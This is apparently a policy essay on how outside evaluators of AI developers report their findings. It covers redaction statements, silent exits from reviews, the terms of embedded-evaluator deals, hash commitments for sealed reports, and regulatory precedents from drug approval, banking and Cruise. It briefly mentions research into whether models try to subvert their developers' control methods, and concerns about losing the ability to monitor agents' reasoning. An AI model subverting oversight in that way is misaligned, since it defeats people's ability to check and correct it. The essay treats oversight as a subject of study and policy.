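When an evaluator states that redactions don't alter a report's conclusions, readers learn something they couldn't from the redactions alone, that someone outside the company has read the missing text, or known what it contained, and made that judgement. The evaluator also risks its reputation on that judgement. If a court or an employee later releases the missing text, anyone can compare the two versions, so an evaluator that expects to stay in business has a reason to be careful.

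A redaction statement covers only what the evaluator knew about. If the developer in the invented case cut the staff's dissent from a report before giving it to the evaluator, the evaluator could still truthfully declare that nobody had removed anything important from the evaluator's own report. The statement therefore needs to come with an account of what the evaluator asked for, what it received and what the developer refused.

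It also concerns the evaluator's conclusions, which may not answer the reader's question. The more modest those conclusions are, the more a developer can remove without affecting them. Suppose the evaluator concludes that "the developer tests its safeguards before release". That conclusion doesn't depend on the 3-in-10 figure, because the ten tests took place whatever their results. The developer could have the figure removed, and the evaluator could still honestly write that the redactions did not matter, even though the figure would matter to a hospital deciding whether to rely on the safeguard.

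Evaluators must also decide how important a passage has to be before they mention its removal. METR explicitly noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. The companies also removed several interesting supporting details that fell below this threshold, so METR did not explicitly note those redactions. METR itself left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Readers would not learn of these choices from a redaction statement, which covers only text that was written and then removed.

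METR volunteered all of this in a footnote and stands by its conclusions. It attributed some of these choices to needing good working relationships with the companies. One reader commented that the footnote might be the most important part of the report, and that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems true of voluntary reviews, though a less candid evaluator could have accepted the same terms without disclosing them.

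### Reviews that disappear

According to the same footnote, the companies could exit silently for any reason. METR wrote its private reports before the companies approved any information for release, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay.

Suppose ten companies enter a review that lets them withdraw before their results are published. The evaluator reaches favourable conclusions about seven and adverse ones about three, and the three withdraw. Readers see seven favourable reports and would reasonably infer that the industry is in good order, although three of the ten companies have a serious problem.

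The seven reports may all be accurate, in which case customers of those companies have learned something true. Readers go wrong when they generalise from the published reports to the industry, or when they try to judge a company that has no published report. They can't tell whether that company withdrew after an adverse report, declined to take part or was never invited. As in Dye's analysis of sellers who stay silent, a company that withholds a bad result looks the same as one that has no result.

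Adding more reviews makes the inference worse, because statistical formulas such as the Wilson range account for chance but not for missing reports. For seven favourable results out of seven, that range is about 65% to 100%, which just includes the true share of 70%. If 100 companies took part and 30 withdrew, readers would see 70 favourable reports out of 70, and the range would narrow to about 95–100%. They would be much more confident of a figure that was still wrong by 30 points.

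If developers can leave an evaluator without disclosing it, they could also shop for a lenient one. Suppose 30 of 100 developers have a serious fault, and an evaluator misses it 20% of the time but never reports a fault in a sound developer. If each developer has one review, evaluators issue 76 favourable reports, and six of them (about 8%) are mistaken. Suppose instead that a developer can silently drop an evaluator and try another, for up to three reviews in total. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent, a developer with a fault has a 49% chance that at least one evaluator misses it (1 − 0.8³). About 15 faulty developers then get a favourable report, and roughly 17% of all favourable reports are mistaken. Few organisations can do this work today, which limits the shopping, but the market for it is growing.

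The silent exit can still be defended. It may persuade a nervous company to join, and a company that leaves after reading its private report can still fix the problems described there. Suppose that without the exit only four of the ten companies would join, all because they expected praise. Readers would see four favourable reports, and the other six companies would learn nothing. METR was running a pilot with no established template and may have had to choose between allowing silent exits and running a smaller review. Nobody outside the pilot can say whether any company used the exit.

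Announcing each review when it begins would remove most of the harm. Readers would then know that ten reviews had started and seven reports had appeared, and could ask the other three companies why. The exit clause that Charnock and colleagues discuss would have a similar effect, because it doesn't let a developer hide that a review had begun. Some companies would leave for innocent reasons, such as a dispute over trade secrets, and would attract undeserved suspicion. They could reduce that suspicion by explaining why they left, which would be harder for a company with a bad result.

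### Bargaining over the next terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently. They would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. As Charnock and colleagues summarise his proposed redaction rule, Anthropic could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and his company endorsed their editorial independence.

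The word "commercially" is the weakest part of the rule, because almost any bad safety result could cost a developer sales. A developer might call an embarrassing figure commercially sensitive and cut it, which an evaluator might see as suppression. If the evaluator has the last word, or can at least publish the disagreement, the developer has to defend each cut. Otherwise, the ban on removing unfavourable findings relies largely on the developer's own restraint.

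In a public letter that month, evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have full editorial control, no significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and no payments that depend on the outcome. They also favour a "safe harbour", a promise by the developer not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, because an evaluator that fears a lawsuit may soften its conclusions.

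The private negotiations seem to have been harder than the public promises suggested. In October, two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, and that both companies were asking for strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person familiar with them.

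The companies' main worry was that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have employees watch evaluators work, and another would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. These measures address the risk of theft without giving the developer power over the report, but constant observation could discourage staff from speaking frankly. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

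Both companies disputed or qualified parts of this account. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. This appears to conflict with the terms of the monitoring pilot, which did not let evaluators independently disclose redactions, though OpenAI may regard the pilot as an exception.

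Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, it had told them they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. The evaluators Anthropic knows least well therefore have the least freedom, and they may also have the fewest reasons to go easy on it. A new evaluator would also have to produce reports that Anthropic was willing to approve before it could expect better terms.

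By October, Anthropic had named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, but was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic had the more specific public rule, but had not yet published an agreement that readers could compare with it. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, argued that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, even when nobody says so.

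### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a good deal from employees, who may know of undocumented problems. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute partly about how staff communicate with outside evaluators. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the first report, from the Wall Street Journal, in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI had parted with them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that they had mishandled sensitive information outside the company's procedures.

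Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that a manager told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

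Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers' open letter says that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI rejected their account. In its statement of 9 October, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) carries in full, the company said that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It did not say publicly what the breach was. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissals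 that it could not discuss, or whether it used a confidentiality rule against inconvenient employees.

The dispute could make evaluators' work harder no matter who is right. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know how to avoid doing the same, so the safest course is to tell METR as little as possible. Mowshowitz also expected a chilling effect in either case. OpenAI could limit the effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, without discussing the three cases.

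### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI has the most detailed public terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to control them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the arrangement, and calls this "meta-transparency". Apollo will publish two reports, each covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

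OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far they prevent readers from checking them, according to its announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An ordinary redaction statement leaves out the second of these explanations, which readers need because an evaluator may be certain of a conclusion that they can no longer check.

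Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish information from its discussions with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Attestation is useful because an engineer's remark over lunch may be mistaken or out of date, whereas a company is answerable for a statement it has formally confirmed. But a company can't easily attest to an opinion it doesn't share. In the invented case, the red-team member who dissented might tell an evaluator that the safeguard wasn't fit for release, and the managers who released the model would probably decline to confirm this. The evaluator could measure the failure rate itself, but no test would show that a team member had objected. Readers might learn only that the company had refused to confirm something,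 and they would have to guess whether it was a serious warning or a misunderstanding.

OpenAI decides much of what Apollo sees. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports, citing TechCrunch, that the agreement limits access to particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they could be unfavourable. It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

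The other three agreements differ:

- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed in October. The two sides also had a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. It may use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved.
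- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Critics objected that none of this amounts to the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wanted to retreat from it quietly. Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams, and that it sets different terms for each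 organisation. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as credible work that OpenAI undertook voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge.

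The critics are right about access, but the publication terms deserve more credit than they received. They let Apollo disclose more than the monitoring pilot that METR and Redwood had described a few weeks earlier would have allowed. Apollo can announce redactions, explain their effect and report a refusal to confirm what staff have said. An evaluator that can describe the limits on its access gives readers a fairly accurate idea of how much to believe, while one that sees more but can't mention what was cut may be unable to tell them how far its published summary reflects the truth, even if it knows it.

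### Proving later what a sealed report contained

An evaluator can also commit to the contents of a report that nobody else may read yet, by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. Suppose an evaluator gives a developer a sealed report containing the 3-in-10 figure, and a court orders its release three years later. Readers could then check the released report against the hash to see whether anyone had edited it in the meantime.

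A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a hash that represents 256 binary digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character, such as a "3" to a "2", gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, or to recover an unknown report from its hash.

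The evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. It finishes the report and adds a long random number, which it keeps secret with the report.
2. It computes the hash of the whole file and publishes the hash with the date.
3. When the report is released, anyone can compute the hash of the released file and compare it with the published one.

If the two match, the released file is the one that existed on that date. If they differ, someone has changed at least one character or released the wrong file.

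The random number stops outsiders from discovering the finding by hashing guesses. If the evaluator hashed only the sentence "The safeguard failed in 3 of 10 trials", an outsider could hash all 11 versions, from 0 failures to 10, and see which one matched. A random number of 128 binary digits multiplies the number of possibilities by about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far too many to try.

If a court releases only part of a report, readers can't check that part against a single hash of the whole. The evaluator can instead hash each section separately, with its own random number, and publish all the hashes. Readers could then check a released section while the others stayed sealed. Evaluators in the position of METR and Redwood in October could publish such hashes beside a short summary, so that readers could check the 61-page report if it ever came out.

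A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the report since the evaluator computed the hash. It does not show that the report was complete or true at that point, because a report with a false failure rate, or one from which the developer has already removed the transcripts, also has a valid hash. A hash also cannot be used to force a report's release or to restore a report that its holder has destroyed.

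A dishonest party might also hash two reports, one frank and one flattering, and later release whichever suited it. Allowing only one published hash per announced review would prevent this, which is another reason to announce reviews at the start. Developers could also hash their test logs as the tests ran, before anyone knew which results would be embarrassing. A later evaluator could then check that nobody had edited the logs, but the hashes wouldn't reveal a test that staff had never logged.

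### How much evaluators should publish

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguish four levels of public disclosure for embedded assessments:

- **No information.** The public doesn't learn that the review took place.
- **A statement that it occurred.** The evaluator names the developer and gives the purpose and dates, but no findings.
- **A summary report.** This adds the scope, the main findings, the access that the evaluator received, the limitations and the recommendations.
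- **A detailed report.** This also explains the methods, the specific findings, the evidence for them and the questions that remain open. It can summarise the contract and any limits it placed on the evaluator.

Charnock and colleagues warn that stating only that a review occurred could create a false sense of security. In the invented case, a summary might mention a serious weakness in one safeguard and say that the evaluator never saw the transcripts. A detailed report could give the failure rate, the number of trials and the attackers' skill level, but omit the wording of the attack.

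They recommend detailed reports at least every three months, which matches California's default schedule for reports on internal use. Evaluators would state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. The developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and when, explain why it declined the rest, and later report on its progress. Readers could then follow a weakness from discovery to repair, which they could not do with the October summary of the monitoring pilot.

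Detailed reports take longer to write and give evaluators and developers more to argue about. They are also more likely to expose something dangerous, and developers may refuse to host evaluators who insist on them. Charnock and colleagues accept these drawbacks, and argue that longer reports matter less than clear commitments about what evaluators will disclose and a guarantee that developers can't block their findings.

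If an evaluator can't obtain all of this, it is still worth insisting on the right to announce the review when it begins, list what it asked for and did not get, and mark where it has made cuts. These terms reveal almost nothing secret, so a developer that refused them would find it hard to justify the refusal by citing trade secrets or the risk of misuse.

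## Whether regulators act on findings that only they can see

An outside evaluator can report that a safeguard failed in 3 of 10 trials, but only a public authority can order a developer to hold back the model because of it. Tiered disclosure therefore depends on officials acting on findings that nobody else can read. AI regulators have almost no record of doing so because their powers are new or weak, but regulators in other industries have a longer one. In four cases, two about medicines, one about a bank and one about a driverless car, the public later learned what officials had known and done about it.

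### Antidepressant trials

An American drug company has some choice over which of its trials to publish in a medical journal, but much less over what it shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support an application, and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It later submits the results and raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. The company therefore can't hide a failed trial from the agency, or change its main measure after seeing the results.

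*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published about the same trials. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Erick Turner had once reviewed drugs for the FDA.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
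|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA counted 38 of 74 (51%) as positive. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was also about a third larger in the published trials (0.41 standard deviations) than in the FDA's data (0.31). For individual drugs, it was between 11% and 69% larger.

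Because the FDA could see unpublished trials, selective publication did not lead it to approve an antidepressant that didn't work. When Turner and colleagues pooled each drug's published and unpublished trials, all 12 drugs still did better than a placebo.

It did not protect people who relied on the journals. Doctors weighed a drug's side effects against a benefit that was smaller than they thought. Researchers planning new trials could also be misled into recruiting too few patients. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41, a trial needs about 93 patients in each group, but for the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, it needs about 163. A researcher who trusted the journals and recruited 93 per group would have had about a 56% chance of detecting the drug's real effect.

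Outsiders could get the FDA's reviews, but findings that are available on request can have little effect on people who don't know they exist. The reviews for the four newer drugs were on the agency's website, and colleagues of the researchers had obtained the other eight through the Freedom of Information Act. But the agency had approved the first of these drugs, Prozac, in 1987, so about 20 years passed before anyone published this comparison for the whole group.

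Turner and colleagues looked only at whether the drugs worked. The FDA's handling of a safety finding about the same kind of drug was less reassuring. By early 2004 an FDA scientist, Andrew Mosholder, had concluded from the companies' trials that antidepressants roughly doubled the risk of suicidal behaviour in children. His managers did not let him present that conclusion to the agency's advisers in February. They doubted that the companies had classified the events consistently, and they asked experts at Columbia University to check. Their work led to a similar result, and in October the FDA ordered its strongest warning. The managers had a scientific reason to wait, but outsiders could press them for an answer only because a newspaper had found out about Mosholder's work.

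Publication has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive. They reported seven of the other 15 (47%) in agreement with the FDA, up from 11% for the older drugs. The inflation of the drugs' average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and to about zero when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Journals accurately reported all the trials of the two newest drugs, but the makers of a third, vilazodone, had left five negative trials unpublished.

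The FDA held the full results in both periods, so its access can't explain the change. The likelier causes are rules that made companies disclose more to everyone else. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish trials that sponsors had not publicly registered in advance, and in 2007 Congress required sponsors of many trials to register them and post the results. Lawsuits and bad publicity may have had as much effect as the rules, since the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines for late results uncollected.

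Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case, because many trials of effective antidepressants fail to show a benefit, which gives companies more to hide. But *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) also found bias among trials of all kinds of new drugs that the agency approved in 2001 and 2002. Companies had published 78% of the trials, and the odds of publication were nearly five times as high for a trial with a favourable result.

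### Letters refusing new drugs

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that explains why. Until 2025 it kept most of these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, and investors and patients usually learned of a refusal from the company, if at all.

Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, led a study of how much companies passed on. Lurie and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, took all 61 applications that first received such a letter from the agency's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. They split the letters and the companies' press releases into separate statements and looked for matches:

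- For 11 letters (18%) the company issued no press release.
- For another 13 (21%) it issued one that matched nothing in the letter.
- Altogether the releases matched 93 of the FDA's 687 statements, or 14%.
- The agency had asked for a new trial of safety or efficacy in 32 letters, and companies mentioned this in 19 cases.
- In seven letters the agency reported more deaths among patients who took the drug. One company mentioned it.

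Press releases are short, so a company can reasonably leave out some of what a letter says, such as a minor fault in a factory's paperwork. Leaving out extra deaths is much harder to excuse. Lurie also told The Rheumatologist that only a minority of the releases clearly stated that the company could not yet sell the drug.

In all 61 cases the FDA had acted on what it knew, because the companies could not market these drugs without its approval. But it couldn't correct a misleading press release without revealing confidential information. Even in its own study, it gave only totals and named no company or drug. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said inaccurate releases drove the agency's staff "crazy" (*FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*, BioSpace, 2026).

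Companies disclosed even less about refuse-to-file letters, which the agency sends when it finds an application too incomplete to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies had announced only 16 of 103 such letters and had disclosed 5% of the agency's 644 reasons for refusal. Most of those reasons were scientific rather than clerical.

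Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, saw Lurie's study as part of an FDA campaign to release the letters. Ten years later, in July 2025, the agency posted more than 200, though most were already public because they concerned drugs it had since approved (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*). The larger change came in September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly, with the company's name but without trade secrets, confidential commercial information or personal details.

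Financial analysts think companies have become more candid as a result. BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that when Disc Medicine announced in February 2026 that the agency had rejected its drug, it published the letter too. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, recalled that when letters were still private, one company kept saying it didn't understand what the FDA wanted. She later obtained the company's letter and the minutes of its meetings with the agency, which showed that the FDA had been clear all along. Baral had seen no formal count of the policy's effects, so the evidence to date consists of impressions and examples. Researchers could now repeat Lurie's comparison using the letters issued since September 2025.

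In April 2026 a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company, arguing that the agency had left confidential details in several of the rejection letters it had published and should involve companies before releasing them. The agency paused publication that month, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. It posted 14 more letters on 10 July, days after confirming the pause. It also proposed a rule to strengthen the legal basis for publishing the letters, because its existing regulations treat even the existence of some applications as confidential. By 12 November the disclosures appeared to have stopped again, according to Liu (2026), *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

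Eva Temkin, a lawyer who says that publishing the letters breaks the FDA's own rules, also warned that it may hinder discussion between the agency and companies, according to RAPS's *Expert*. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, expects both sides to write differently once they know that the public will read the letters, but thinks they will soon adapt. They can still speak freely in meetings, because the minutes remain private.

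### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly technology companies and their investors. The bank put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank the day after that, when customers were expected to withdraw about $100 billion more.

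Its supervisors had seen many of the problems. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave Congress a timeline that month:

- **Late 2021:** supervisors issued six findings about how the bank planned for a shortage of cash.
- **May 2022:** they issued three more, about weak oversight by the board, poor risk management and the bank's internal audit.
- **Summer 2022:** they lowered its management rating, so that it no longer counted as "well managed" and faced limits on growth by acquisition.
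- **October 2022:** they told senior managers that they were worried about the bank's exposure to interest rates.
- **November 2022:** they issued a formal finding on that subject.

When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had begun preparing an informal enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022 but had not delivered it.

In April, the Federal Reserve (2023) published Barr's review of its supervision and regulation of Silicon Valley Bank. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had done too little to make it fix the ones they identified. He also blamed a change in the Fed's approach, which KQED summarises as a combination of looser rules from 2019 for all but the largest banks and a cultural shift towards less assertive policing.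 Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting.

Customers and shareholders could not see the confidential findings or ratings. Bank supervisors defend this secrecy mainly on the grounds that disclosure could cause a run. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $105 million if it keeps them for ten years, but only $80 million if it has to sell them today. The bank can pay everyone if they are patient, but if they all want their money now, it can pay only the first $80 million, so anyone who expects others to withdraw has a reason to hurry. A poor rating, if published, could start such a run and destroy a bank that its supervisors might have repaired. Deposit insurance reduces the danger, but about 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured.

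Critics answer that publicizing a bank's troubles has often not caused a run. Since about 1990, American supervisors have had to announce their formal enforcement actions. R. Alton Gilbert and Mark Vaughan, in *Do Depositors Care about Enforcement Actions?* (2001), studied 87 such announcements by the Federal Reserve and found no unusual withdrawals. In May 2009, during a financial crisis, the government published stress tests of 19 large banks and stated that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. No run followed, though the government had promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise from investors.

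Neither example shows what would have happened in California. Most depositors in the 1990s had insurance, while Silicon Valley Bank's were uninsured, well connected and able to move money by phone. Publishing the lower rating in the summer of 2022 could have started the run sooner. It could also have persuaded customers to spread their money among several banks while there was still time, or pushed managers to reduce their risks. Secrecy did not prevent the run, and it kept customers from asking why the bank's problems remained unresolved.

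Publication alone might not have been enough either. The bank's public accounts for 2022 showed that one large group of bonds was worth about $15 billion less than the bank had recorded, a gap nearly as large as its shareholders' equity of about $16 billion. A few investors and journalists noticed, but most depositors stayed until March 2023.

The bank-run argument applies poorly to AI. If customers abandon the hypothetical model because its safeguard fails in 30% of trials, their leaving does not weaken the safeguard. The published failure rate might attract attackers, but fixing the fault would remove that danger. An AI regulator therefore has less reason than a bank supervisor to keep a failure rate secret while it presses for a fix.

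### Cruise

In the Cruise case, the company initially gave officials an incomplete account. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

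The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. On a video call the morning after the crash, employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to cover events after the crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the report then or in another it filed ten days after the crash.

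On 3 October, Cruise also met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued its permits for driverless cars. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned any further movement. Cruise said that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. The firm found that employees had wanted the video to "speak for itself" and had not mentioned the dragging when the video failed to show it. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the time of the meeting. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive the DMV.

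The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. One of its grounds was that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its cars.

Cruise received three modest penalties. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). California's utilities commission, which licensed Cruise's paid rides, fined the company $112,500. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false record to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years, partly because the company had published its internal investigation, shared some privileged documents and parted with the employees responsible.

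The fines come to about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm. It stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension, its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a year later. Several other things had gone wrong at Cruise by then, but a regulator that can withdraw a licence has a stronger threat than one that can only impose fines of this size.

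Cruise's written report described a real crash but omitted the worst part. It resembles the summary in the invented case, where the developer told the regulator of "a partial weakness in one safeguard". Cruise's false account failed because California officials could learn about the crash from someone else. An AI regulator that receives only a developer's summary of a private test may have no other source.

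### Why the outcomes differed

The table compares what each regulator knew and could do.

| | Antidepressant trials | Drug refusal letters | Silicon Valley Bank | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the regulator have the full record? | Yes, including raw data | Yes | It had most of it, but underestimated the danger | NHTSA had the video within a day; the DMV said it did not for ten more |
| Could it compel the record? | Yes, as a condition of approval | Yes, as a condition of approval | Yes, through examinations | Yes, through reporting rules and permits |
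| What happened if it did nothing? | The company could not sell the drug | The company could not sell the drug | The bank stayed open | The taxis kept running |
| Who could check on it? | Researchers, through its published reviews and records requests | Almost nobody until 2025 | State supervisors, who also worked in secret | Other agencies, journalists and witnesses |
| What did it do? | Based approvals on all the trials | Refused approval, but let misleading announcements stand | Raised the problems without getting them fixed | The DMV suspended the permits once it knew |

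All four regulators could demand information, so that power does not explain the differences. The consequence of doing nothing explains more. A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell, so an official who is unsure can keep a drug off the market by asking for another trial. A bank stays open while its supervisor is unsure, and the supervisor must build a case strong enough to overcome the bank's objections before anything changes. The Fed's supervisors spent months gathering evidence and drafting documents while the bank carried on much as before.

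Officials who oversee AI are mostly in the supervisor's position. No law in California, New York or Illinois requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine one that refuses, but it has to start that process itself. If officials received the full 3-in-10 report and hesitated, the developer would release the model. A deadline could help. For example, the law could give a regulator 30 days after learning of a serious weakness to order a repair or record in writing why it has not.

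Outside checks also give officials more reason to decide carefully, because they know that someone will later compare their decisions with the evidence. In banking, this comparison usually comes after a bank fails, too late to help its customers. A regulator could instead publish the number of unresolved findings and how long they have been open, without naming companies or describing the weaknesses.

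### Successes that nobody hears about

Silicon Valley Bank and Cruise show how closed supervision can break down, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, because both became famous by going wrong. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 confidential findings and handles 950 properly. Twenty of the 50 it neglects end in public disasters, while only ten of the 950 successes become known. The public then hears of 30 cases, and the regulator failed in two-thirds of them, although its real failure rate was 5%.

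The two studies of medicines have less of this problem, because Lurie and colleagues used every letter that met their criteria and Turner and colleagues used every qualifying trial of 12 drugs. In both studies, the FDA's private review served its main purpose. But drug approval has stronger safeguards against delay and neglect than most regulation, so these results may not hold elsewhere.

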